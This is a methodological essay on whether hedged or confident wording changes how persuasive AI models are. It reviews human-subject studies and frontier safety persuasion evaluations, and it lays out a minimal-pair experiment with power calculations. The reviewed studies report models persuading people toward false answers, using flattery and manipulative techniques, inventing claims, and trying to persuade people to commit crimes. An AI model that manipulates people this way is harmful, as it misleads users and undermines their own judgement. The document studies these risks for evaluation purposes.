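The third experiment also included a group who saw only an unhedged hint, "The correct answer is", followed by the assigned answer. The hint succeeded on the last question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for full conversations. Jones and colleagues assigned participants to the two formats at random, so something in the conversations other than flat assertion must have been persuasive. The reasons the model gave are the obvious explanation, although the model could also answer objections and build rapport.

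A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Across all five questions, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The model's messages were again much longer, with a median of 237 characters compared with 56, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the model's manner from the effect of message length.

To find out which strategies worked, the researchers had a language model label features of all 3,563 conversations. One common strategy was acknowledging the user's view, as in "I get why you'd think that, but". This resembles the parts of intellectual humility that involve respect and attention to counterpoints. It seemed to backfire, as the odds of success were 61% lower when models used it.

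Acknowledgement predicted failure to persuade, but not significantly once Jones and colleagues analysed the strategies together and controlled for the user's objections and questions. A user who keeps objecting gives the model more to acknowledge and is also harder to persuade, so the initial association does not show that humility makes a model less persuasive.

Flattery was a more robust predictor of success. It still predicted success when the researchers looked only at the model's first message and controlled for measurable features of the user's first message. But a model may flatter users who already sound persuadable in ways the labels missed, and Jones and colleagues say only random assignment could show whether flattery itself caused the success.

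### More information as a rival explanation

Two larger projects did randomise features that might explain a model's persuasiveness, though neither randomised its confidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. They measured opinions before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average effect of each change:

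| Change | Points of extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Model trained with ten times as much computing power | +1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Prompt to give facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 |

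The prompt for facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Storytelling, moral appeals and other psychological techniques were less persuasive, some even less so than the basic prompt. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

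The claims did not need to be true to persuade people. When researchers prompted the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But false claims did not seem to be more persuasive, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told simply to provide it.

This suggests that a humble model might also persuade less because it makes fewer claims. Suppose that a model told to sound humble leaves out facts it is unsure of, and so makes five fewer claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, it would lose 1.5 points even if its tone had no effect on readers.

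However, like the number of maximizers, the number of claims was not randomised. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts, and a prompt to give facts may also make a model sound surer or better organised. The number of claims doesn't explain the whole gain in persuasion either. In the open models, choosing among draft replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points.

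### Holding an AI to human length and speed

The second project comes closer to randomising the amount of information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI models competed against debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place.

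In the second experiment, the researchers also limited some of the AI conversations to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages:

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds per reply | Points behind the unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

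Coaching alone had not made the debaters as persuasive as the AI, but the two were equally persuasive once the AI's output was limited (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven. We would expect this if the lost persuasion came mainly from lost information.

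The researchers assigned the limit at random, so it clearly caused the loss. But they changed length and speed together, and shorter messages contain less of everything, including repetition and confident phrases. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that output matters and weaker evidence that the number of claims explains the loss.

The size of the loss also suggests that additional claims have diminishing returns. At 0.30 points per claim, 25 fewer claims would mean a loss of 7.5 points, but the actual loss was 4.2 points. A reader who has already seen 30 facts about a policy is probably not persuaded much further by another one.

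These conversations also directly challenge the explanation from the quiz. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders even though it used fewer maximizers and boosters. If maximizers help, they should have favoured the humans. The AI also used fewer hedges, so plain wording may have had an effect like the one Wu and colleagues found. But adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce the AI's advantage.

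That adjustment relies on wording nobody randomised, so it can't prove that tone is irrelevant. A hedge could still make a model a point or two less persuasive in a long conversation. But the comparison does rule out a general rule that models beat people because they use more words like "absolutely".

### What conversation does to a minimal pair

Researchers can hold the content of a single text fixed because they finish writing it before anyone reads it. In a conversation, the reader helps decide what comes next. For example, a model might open with "Closing Mill Street will undoubtedly help shops" and, when a reader asks how it knows, cite sales figures from a similar street. If it had opened with "I'm no planner, but closing Mill Street might help shops", the same reader might have asked about deliveries, and the model might have conceded that they would be a problem. The two conversations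 would then differ in content as well as confidence.

Let D be the instruction, with D = 1 for "sound humble" and D = 0 for "sound confident". The model's first message depends on D. The reader's reply depends on that message, and the model's second message depends on the instruction and everything said so far. Only D is random. The experiment can estimate:

Effect of the instruction = E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

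The effect of the instruction is a sound causal effect, but it includes everything the instruction changes, including the questions readers ask and the facts the model gives. Like the document effect, it therefore includes differences in content. Here the instruction causes those differences, whereas humble and confident writers would have written different things anyway.

This is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to add "sound humble" to a model's instructions, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether readers respond to the hedges themselves.

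Comparing only conversations that went the same way, such as those in which the reader asked for evidence, can create an effect where none exists. Suppose each group has 50 sceptical readers, who end at 40 out of 100 whatever the tone, and 50 trusting readers, who end at 60. Only the sceptics ask for evidence after a confident opening, but half the trusting readers also ask after a humble one. Among readers who asked, the confident group averages 40 and the humble group averages (50 × 40 + 25 × 60)/75 = 46.7. The humble opening appears almost seven points more persuasive only because more trusting readers asked for evidence after it.

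The same problem arises if researchers discard conversations in which the model conceded. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models arguing for a false answer conceded in 11.0% of conversations when the user had disagreed at the start and in 2.6% when the user had agreed. If a model told to sound humble concedes more often, dropping those conversations would remove users who are hard to persuade mainly from the humble group. Researchers should therefore analyse every conversation according to the instruction the model received, and report concessions separately.

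Researchers can keep more control by measuring attitudes after the first message, when the two versions can still be a true minimal pair. They can also have the model draft each reply in a plain tone and then rewrite it in the assigned tone. This stops the tone instruction from directly changing which facts the model chooses, although readers' replies will still make the two conversations diverge.

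Length needs attention too, since humble replies tend to be longer and models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers who limited the AI to human length solved this by adjusting the limit each day. If E is the desired average, M the average so far and p the share of the data already collected, the next target is:

Next target = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

If the desired average is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. The final average will be 51 if the model keeps to that target. A researcher could use the same method to give humble and confident conversations the same average length, though individual messages would still differ.

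### Assigning one strategy to a whole dialogue

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, show what a randomised instruction looks like in practice. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on teachers expressing political views in class. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two control conditions or one of four strategies:

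- a single general message
- a single message written for that participant
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change their minds

GPT-4 wrote each message afresh, so every participant read slightly different wording. Argyle and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it serves the same purpose as using many base texts.

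The researchers then checked that the strategies differed in presentation but drew on similar arguments. An experiment on humility would need this check and a stricter one, because two conversations can cover the same arguments but differ in whether shops "will gain" or "might gain", or in whether they give four facts for the point or one.

All four strategies changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. The researchers found no clear advantage for either conversation or personal tailoring, although they had expected the motivational interview to work best and the general message worst. They had enough participants to detect differences of two points or more, but the effect of a difference in tone could easily be smaller.

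Hackenburg and colleagues did find that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. It is uncertain why the two projects' results differed. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, whose conversations may have contained more information than GPT-4's, but the projects also covered different countries and issues.

Argyle and colleagues also measured whether participants came to see their opponents' views as reasonable and worthy of respect. Persuasion had weak and inconsistent effects on this, even when people moved closer to the other side's position. Humble wording might make readers more respectful of the other side without changing their view of the policy, and an experiment that measured only policy attitudes would not detect this effect.

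A dialogue experiment could separate the effects of tone and information by randomising both. Half the models would be told to sound humble and half to sound confident. Within each half, some would choose their own facts and others would have to give the same three. If the humble instruction reduced persuasion by five points when models chose their own facts but by one point when the facts were fixed, most of the loss would have come from what the humble models left out.

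## Persuasion tests in frontier safety evaluations and models as judges

Before releasing a new model, some AI developers test how persuasive it can be when it tries to influence people or simulated people. These tests rarely show why the model succeeds, which a minimal-pair experiment could partly explain. Many of the tests also use language models in place of human readers. This is cheap but risky for research on humility, because a model may react to hedges differently from a person.

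### Which results would make developers act

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that makes severe harm more likely. Google calls this level exploratory and expects it may change.

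An alert threshold gives earlier warning. If a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans would involve safeguards such as extra safety training and monitoring, but Google may just update the threshold if it decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. If a model reaches the critical level, Google can release it only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case and accepted the remaining risk.

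The main persuasion test in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had 610 participants in the UK. Researchers told a model to argue for a position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. One group talked with this model, and the other read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured participants' opinions before and after, and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

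Google compares the chatbot and flashcard groups using odds ratios. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, the highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of flashcard readers changed their beliefs (odds of 0.25), that ratio would mean odds of 0.9 for the chatbot group, or about 47%. The reported ratio was below the alert threshold, but the model card doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below.

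A single ratio also can't cover every use of a model. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. Success in one area, such as investment decisions, did not predict success in another, such as choosing dietary supplements.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, concentrates on three categories of dangerous capability, and persuasion is no longer one of them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under that version of the framework, OpenAI would not hold back a release because of a persuasion score. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might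 now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

In 2024, Anthropic studied persuasion by asking people how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy that year, it acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also measures attitude change in people, and its researchers worked on the conversation experiment with 76,977 UK adults. The institute does not decide whether a company may release a model.

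### A Chinese test with a model as the audience

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory rely more on simulated audiences. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, they had ten models try to reverse the opinion of another model, called the voter. They summarise an earlier experiment with people on nine controversial topics, but all the new persuasion results come from model audiences.

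The shift value measures how far the voter's opinion moved towards the position the persuader argued for, much like the belief shift Wu and colleagues used. The success rate is the share of conversations with a shift above zero. Average shifts ranged from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro, and success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%.

The two measures can rank models differently because even the smallest shift counts as a success. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had a larger average shift than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (3.64 against 3.25) but succeeded less often (82.2% against 95.5%).

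The results also changed with the task. In a second test, the models tried to manipulate how another model voted. Doubao went from the lowest success rate to the highest, at 94.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from joint first to seventh. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two success-rate rankings was only about 0.1.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates partly to the audience models, which developers train to please users rather than resist them. When the researchers trained two small Qwen models on examples of how people resist persuasion, the average shift against the same range of persuaders fell by 62% for one and 49% for the other. A large shift may therefore depend as much on the audience model's compliance as on the persuader's skill.

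### What a minimal pair could add to a safety test

Google's comparison with flashcards measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two groups, including conversation, length, evidence, manipulative techniques and tone. To isolate tone, Google could add a third group that talks to the same model, with a second program adding hedges to each reply.

Suppose 20% of flashcard readers change their beliefs, as before, compared with 47% of people who talk to the ordinary chatbot and 44% of those who talk to the hedged one. Hedging would then lower the odds ratio from 3.6 to about 3.1. Google would learn that tone is one reason for the high score, but that the model would keep most of its persuasive effect if it sounded humbler.

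Google would need a much larger sample to detect the difference in the example. If it split the 421 people in its chatbot condition evenly between the two tones, the 95% interval around the estimated difference would be about ±10 percentage points, more than three times the difference in the example.

Even a very precise result from a minimal-pair experiment would not show how persuasive a model can be at its best, because the experiment deliberately limits the model's choice of arguments, techniques and tone. Safety testers try to draw out a model's full ability by telling it to persuade and letting it make those choices. The experiment also provides little evidence about misuse, because someone who wanted to manipulate others could delete the instruction to sound humble.

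A minimal pair also doesn't measure harm. If hedges lower support for closing Mill Street by three points, the consequences are probably minor, but a three-point rise in the share of patients who stop taking a necessary medicine could cause deaths. To estimate harm, researchers need to know what the model is persuading people to do, how many people it reaches and whether they act on it.

### Nine automated tests that disagree

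Language models can replace people in persuasion tests in two ways. A model judge rates how persuasive a text is, which corresponds to perceived persuasiveness. A simulated reader plays the person the text is meant to persuade and reports that person's view before and after reading, which corresponds to attitude change.

Automated tests are quick and can cover deception that would be unethical to try on people. But Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, found that these tests often give conflicting results about which models are persuasive. They adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models, using GPT-4.1 mini for any simulated readers and GPT-4o for any judges.

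One test gave unstable results, so they left it out of most of the analysis. The table shows the other eight, with the correlation between each test's ranking and the models' general capability, which the researchers measured with tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following:

| Test | The model's task | What determines the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a claim about a social or political issue | Simulated reader's change of view | 0.90 |
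| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Simulated reader's change of intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Program trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a codeword without noticing | Use of the codeword, and a model judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | Model judge | 0.50 |
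| MakeMePay | Con someone into giving money | Amount donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Argue for a false fact | Simulated reader's answer | −0.57 |

The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Random noise explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. Among the five most advanced models, which are the main focus of safety frameworks, the average was 0.00, although an estimate from five models is imprecise.

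The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. The five tests of ordinary persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three manipulation tests (MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim) were almost uncorrelated, with an average of 0.03. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five ordinary tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. But with only eight tests, this grouping was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 18 groupings they tried.

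Model rankings can also depend on the simulated reader. Reduce Meat has two, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the models' rankings with the two readers were somewhat opposite (a correlation of −0.30). In two other tests, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model changed the rankings much less (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83).

Most of the eight tests gave nearly the same ranking when the researchers scored the 15 models on different halves of the items, yet the rankings differed between tests. A test can therefore be highly consistent without measuring persuasion in general. These results don't show that model judges misjudge tone, because comparing 15 models is different from comparing two versions of one text.

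### A judge that dislikes hedges

Two studies found that tone affects model judges' scores when it shouldn't. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues had models evaluate answers that contained hedges or confidence markers. All the judges they tested, including GPT-4o, tended to penalise both, but hedges more. In *Style over Substance*, models reviewing research papers also gave lower scores to hedged rewrites.

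Human readers in Wu and colleagues' experiment also responded best to plain answers and worst to hedged ones, which makes it harder to notice when a model judge penalises hedging itself. If a model judge produces the same order in a persuasion experiment, it may be predicting how people would react, or it may be marking down hedged text as it would in any setting.

Let τ be the true effect of humble wording on human readers, and let b be the judge's average extra reaction to the same wording. The experiment then estimates:

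Judge's estimate = τ + b

Suppose the humble and confident arguments for closing Mill Street persuade people equally well, so τ = 0. If the judge takes four points off for hedges, the estimated effect of humility on persuasiveness will be −4 points. Adding thousands more arguments would make this estimate very precise, but it would still measure the judge's penalty for hedges instead of the effect on readers.

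Rewriting every text twice doesn't help either, because only the humble rewrite contains the hedges that the judge dislikes.

General agreement with people does not rule out this bias. On 211 human verdicts for the Rationale test, GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's 77% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62), which is fairly good. But a judge could share people's preference for arguments with sales figures and still score every humble version four points too low. The researcher needs to check whether the judge and human readers agree about the difference between versions.

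A human subsample can test this. The researcher picks some of the pairs at random, shows each reader one version, and compares the readers' average difference with the judge's difference on the same pairs. This also gives a correction:

Corrected effect = judge's effect on all pairs + (human effect − judge's effect on the subsample)

Suppose the judge finds an effect of −4.0 across 2,000 pairs and −4.2 in a random subsample of 200. Readers of those 200 pairs show an effect of −1.0. The corrected estimate is −4.0 + (−1.0 + 4.2) = −0.8, so most of the apparent penalty for humility came from the judge's error.

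The human data limit how precise the correction can be. If 4,000 people each read one text from the subsample, and their final attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval is at least ±1.5 points. The corrected result would therefore be compatible with no effect. The 2,000 judged pairs add little precision unless the judge can predict in which pairs tone affects people more, so a judge is most useful for choosing and checking texts before people read them.

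In the human subsample, the researcher must also measure the outcome they care about. If the experiment is about attitude change, asking people which version they find more persuasive would check the judge against another proxy. The researcher should check each kind of hedge separately, because a judge might penalise "I'm no planner" but not "probably".

Simulated readers can also hide a real effect of humble wording, even if they have no bias against hedges. If a compliant model moves towards the persuader in 98% of conversations, as the voter did with the most successful persuaders in the Shanghai test, one tone has little room to do better than another.

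### Willingness to persuade and success

A low score on a persuasion test can mean that a model persuades badly or that it declined to try. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as zero persuasion. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every MakeMeSay game, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it could have played. When the researchers excluded refusals and empty replies, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

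Indirect refusals are harder to spot than outright ones. In the False Claim test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If its corrections never misled the reader, its overall success rate would be about 0.36 × 91% = 33%, lower than that of a much weaker persuader that always tried and succeeded 40% of the time.

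The 91% may overstate the model's ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol might have corrected the most implausible claims and argued only for the easier ones. But it shows that a model can score low on manipulation even if it would be very effective without its safety training.

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured whether models are willing to persuade, rather than whether they succeed. Their Attempt-to-Persuade Eval prompts models to persuade a simulated user on topics that range from harmless opinions to terrorist recruitment, and another model judges whether each message tries to persuade. The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily tried to persuade someone else to commit one. It also found that GPT and Claude models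 had become less willing to do this and Gemini models more willing.

A model can also use manipulative techniques more often without being measurably more persuasive. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade, but Google found no significant difference in how far the two models changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

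*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques without being asked to. It simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, mostly about everyday questions and requests for advice. At least one persuasive technique appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4% of Reddit comments on the same questions. However, the most common technique was "logical appeal", so a reply could count as persuasion because it gave reasons for its advice. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

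This distinction matters for experiments on tone because an instruction to sound humble may also make a model less willing to argue. Suppose a model argues for 90 of 100 false claims when told to sound confident and 60 when told to sound humble, and convinces readers half the time in both cases. The confident version succeeds with 45 claims and the humble one with 30. This difference comes entirely from the model's willingness to argue, since readers found both tones equally persuasive.

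## A complete experiment on a current model, worked through with numbers

Suppose researchers want to know how much a new chatbot's persuasiveness depends on how confident it sounds. They could have the model write 100 political arguments, make a humble and a confident version of each, and test them on 4,000 people. This design avoids most of the faults in the earlier experiments, but it tests only a narrow kind of humility.

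### One hundred arguments in the model's own words

The base texts should be arguments that the model writes without instructions about tone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, collected such texts from 24 models. They used three slightly different prompts, each asking for about 200 words in favour of a policy, so that the results did not depend on any one prompt. With ten policies, this produced 720 messages, which they tested on 25,982 Americans.

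The effect on readers' attitudes varied more between messages (a standard deviation of 3.42 percentage points) and between issues (2.32) than between models (0.98). One argument on each of 100 issues is therefore a better sample than ten arguments on each of ten, because it averages over more issues.

The issues could come from the list that Hackenburg and colleagues built for their conversation experiments. They took 611 topics from the website of the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o cut them to 384. They then added 360 policy positions written by GPT-4o, half liberal and half conservative, and filtered the combined list by hand to 697. The new experiment could use 100 of these, drawn at random with a fixed number from each policy area and political side. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) recommends this kind of systematic, documented selection because unsystematic choices make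 confounds likely. The experiment should leave out any issue on which nearly everyone in a pilot survey already agrees with the argument, since those readers can hardly be persuaded further.

For each issue, the researchers keep the model's first usable reply, meaning one that is readable, on topic and on the right side. Picking the best of several would make the model look more persuasive than it normally is. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 matched human judgements on these three points 96% of the time, but only 91.5% of the time on which side a message took. People should therefore check the side themselves.

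The researchers also record which factual claims are true, because it is good for a false claim to become less persuasive. They should not correct false claims, because one group will read exactly what the model wrote. If a false claim could do real harm, they replace the whole text.

### Three phrases in each version

The experiment varies whether the writer expresses personal doubt or personal certainty, using phrases that leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The list of phrases excludes "might" because that word weakens the claim itself.

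| Position in the text | Humble version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main demand | "I think" | "I'm certain" |
| Before the main reason | "I could be wrong, but" | "I have no doubt that" |
| Before the last recommendation | "It seems to me that" | "It's obvious to me that" |

The two phrases in each row have the same number of words and both use the first person, so the versions are the same length and sound about equally personal.

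A script first deletes any expressions of this kind that the model used on its own, from a longer list that includes "clearly", "undoubtedly" and "in my opinion". A language model then receives the stripped text with this instruction, once with the humble phrases and once with the confident ones:

> Insert the three phrases in the positions given. Change capital letters and punctuation where the grammar requires it. Do not add, remove or replace any other word. If a phrase does not fit, reply only with "REJECT".

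Here is a shortened example:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The city should close Mill Street to cars. Shops will clearly gain from the extra people on foot, and delivery vans can use the lane behind them. The council should start with a six-month trial. |
| Humble | I think the city should close Mill Street to cars. I could be wrong, but shops will gain from the extra people on foot, and delivery vans can use the lane behind them. It seems to me that the council should start with a six-month trial. |
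| Confident | I'm certain the city should close Mill Street to cars. I have no doubt that shops will gain from the extra people on foot, and delivery vans can use the lane behind them. It's obvious to me that the council should start with a six-month trial. |

Both versions go through the model once. Freer rewriting would require RATE's double rewrites, but here a script can confirm that nothing else has changed. A full 200-word argument would have about one marker per 70 words, closer to ordinary writing than the one per 12 in the scanner testimonial.

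Because of this control, the humble version contains no expressions of respect for opponents and no replies to objections. Even if these phrases make no difference, other kinds of humility might.

Three different language models should insert the phrases, each making both versions of a third of the base texts. If the effect appears only in the texts one model edited, the cause is probably how that model edits, such as where it puts the phrases when an argument has two main reasons.

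### Rejection rules

The researchers fix these rules before they collect any data:

| Check | Method | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A script counts the words | The two versions differ by more than one word |
| Other wording | A script deletes the listed phrases and compares the rest with the stripped original | Anything differs except capitals and punctuation |
| Claims | Two people compare the versions, shown in random order | Either person thinks one version demands more, promises more or gives a different reason |
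| Fluency | The same two people read each version | Either person finds a phrase ungrammatical or out of place |
| Perceived confidence | Separate raters score each text from 0 to 100 | The confident versions average less than 10 points above the humble ones |

The script would reject "I think the city should consider closing Mill Street", which weakens the demand, and "I have no doubt that every shop will gain", which widens the claim. But it would pass "I have no doubt that critics expect shops to lose trade", where the model has attached the writer's certainty to the opponents' argument, a mistake only a careful reader would catch.

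The two auditors will notice the tone, but they should not know what the researchers expect to find or which model edited each pair. The researchers can hide ten faulty pairs among the real ones, for example with "will" changed to "may" in one version. If the auditors miss more than one of the ten, two new people repeat the audit.

When a version fails, the model gets two more attempts. After a third failure, the researchers drop that base text from every group, including the group that reads the originals, and draw another issue from the same policy area. If they dropped only the failed version, the groups would read about different issues.

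The last check applies to the whole set of texts. If each version gets ten ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap for a single pair has a standard error of about 11 points, so many good pairs would fail by chance if checked individually. The average gap over 100 pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The raters should also score the originals, because Wu and colleagues could not tell whether their readers judged plain answers more or less confident than answers with confidence markers.

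### Four groups of readers

The researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to each of four groups, which read humble versions, confident versions, originals or unrelated texts. Everyone reads two texts. People in the first three groups read about two different political issues, both in their group's version, because a reader who saw both tones might guess the purpose of the experiment. The control group reads about a topic such as houseplants and answers the same political questions as the other groups.

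The 2024 experiment gave its control group nothing to read, while *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an unrelated video as the control for its immigration issue. An unrelated text of the same length seems better here, since it takes as much time and patience to read as the arguments do.

Readers report their support for each policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. They then rate how persuasive the text was on a five-point scale and, finally, how confident it sounded. Asking about support twice makes the estimates more precise, but it may also make them larger. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) reports two survey experiments that found larger effects when the same people's attitudes were measured repeatedly, apparently because people took the chance to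 revise their answers. The researchers should therefore be careful when comparing their effect sizes with those from experiments that asked only once.

Everyone in the three political groups sees the same label, "An AI model wrote this text". The label may not matter much. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages credited to an expert AI model, a human expert or no one. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95% interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more, so a modest effect is still possible.

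In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels did reduce belief in the claims implied by AI-made images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. The difference makes sense, because an image can mislead just by being artificial, while the quality of a policy argument depends on its reasons. Neither study varied the tone, so a label could still change how readers respond to hedged wording.

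The researchers could randomise the label to test whether it changes the effect of tone. But they would need about four times as many readers to detect, with the same power, even a change as large as the effect of tone itself. They would do better to keep one label and limit the conclusion to text that readers know an AI wrote.

### The regression

Let Y be reader i's support after reading base text j, coded so that higher numbers are closer to the position the text argues for. The model is:

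Yᵢⱼ = α + β_H·Hᵢ + β_C·Cᵢ + β_O·Oᵢ + γXᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + hⱼHᵢ + cⱼCᵢ + oⱼOᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- H, C and O equal 1 for readers of humble, confident and original texts, and 0 for everyone else. All three are 0 for the control group.
- β_H, β_C and β_O are the average effects of the three versions compared with the control group.
- X is the reader's support before reading.
- uᵢ allows for some readers agreeing more than others with whatever they read.
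- vⱼ allows for some issues being more popular than others.
- hⱼ, cⱼ and oⱼ let the effect of each version differ from one base text to the next.
- e is what remains unexplained.

The feature effect is β_H − β_C. Leaving out hⱼ and cⱼ would mean assuming that tone has the same effect in every text, and the 95% interval would be too narrow for conclusions about arguments in general. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) criticises psychologists for seldom accounting for the sampling of their materials, despite many warnings.

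A much simpler calculation should give almost the same answer as the regression if every version of every text has the same number of readers. It starts with the humble version's average minus the confident version's average for each of the 100 base texts. The mean of these differences is the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by 10, the square root of 100, is its standard error. If the two answers differ much, something has probably gone wrong with the regression.

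The researchers should also repeat the analysis, leaving out one issue at a time, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their petition experiments, to check whether any single issue produces the result.

### Why more readers can't replace more texts

The best available guess at the effect of humble wording on ratings is the drop of 0.16 points on a five-point scale that Tierney and colleagues found. Assume that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and that each reader reads one text. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, each version needs:

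n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.16² ≈ 882 readers

This assumes the same effect in every text. If the effect varies, the texts are a source of chance error too. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings, τ the standard deviation of the effect across texts, n the number of readers per version and K the number of base texts. Then:

Standard error = √(2σ²/n + τ²/K)

Power ≈ Φ(0.16/standard error − 1.96)

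Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. More readers shrink only the first term under the square root. Suppose τ is 0.2, so that humble wording helps in about one text in five even though it hurts on average. The results are:

| Base texts | Power with 882 readers per version | Power with unlimited readers | Readers per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 72% | Impossible |
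| 20 | 60% | 95% | 2,277 |
| 50 | 71% | Over 99% | 1,169 |
| 100 | 75% | Over 99% | 1,006 |

The power figures for ten texts are slightly too high. With so few texts, a proper test uses a stricter threshold for significance, which lowers the power to about 39% with 882 readers and 61% with unlimited readers.

The table depends heavily on τ, which nobody seems to have measured for tone. There is good evidence that political messages of the same type vary a great deal. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) wrote 336 short arguments on 12 British policy issues, using 14 kinds of rhetoric on each side of every issue. They showed pairs of these arguments to 3,317 people and asked which was more persuasive.

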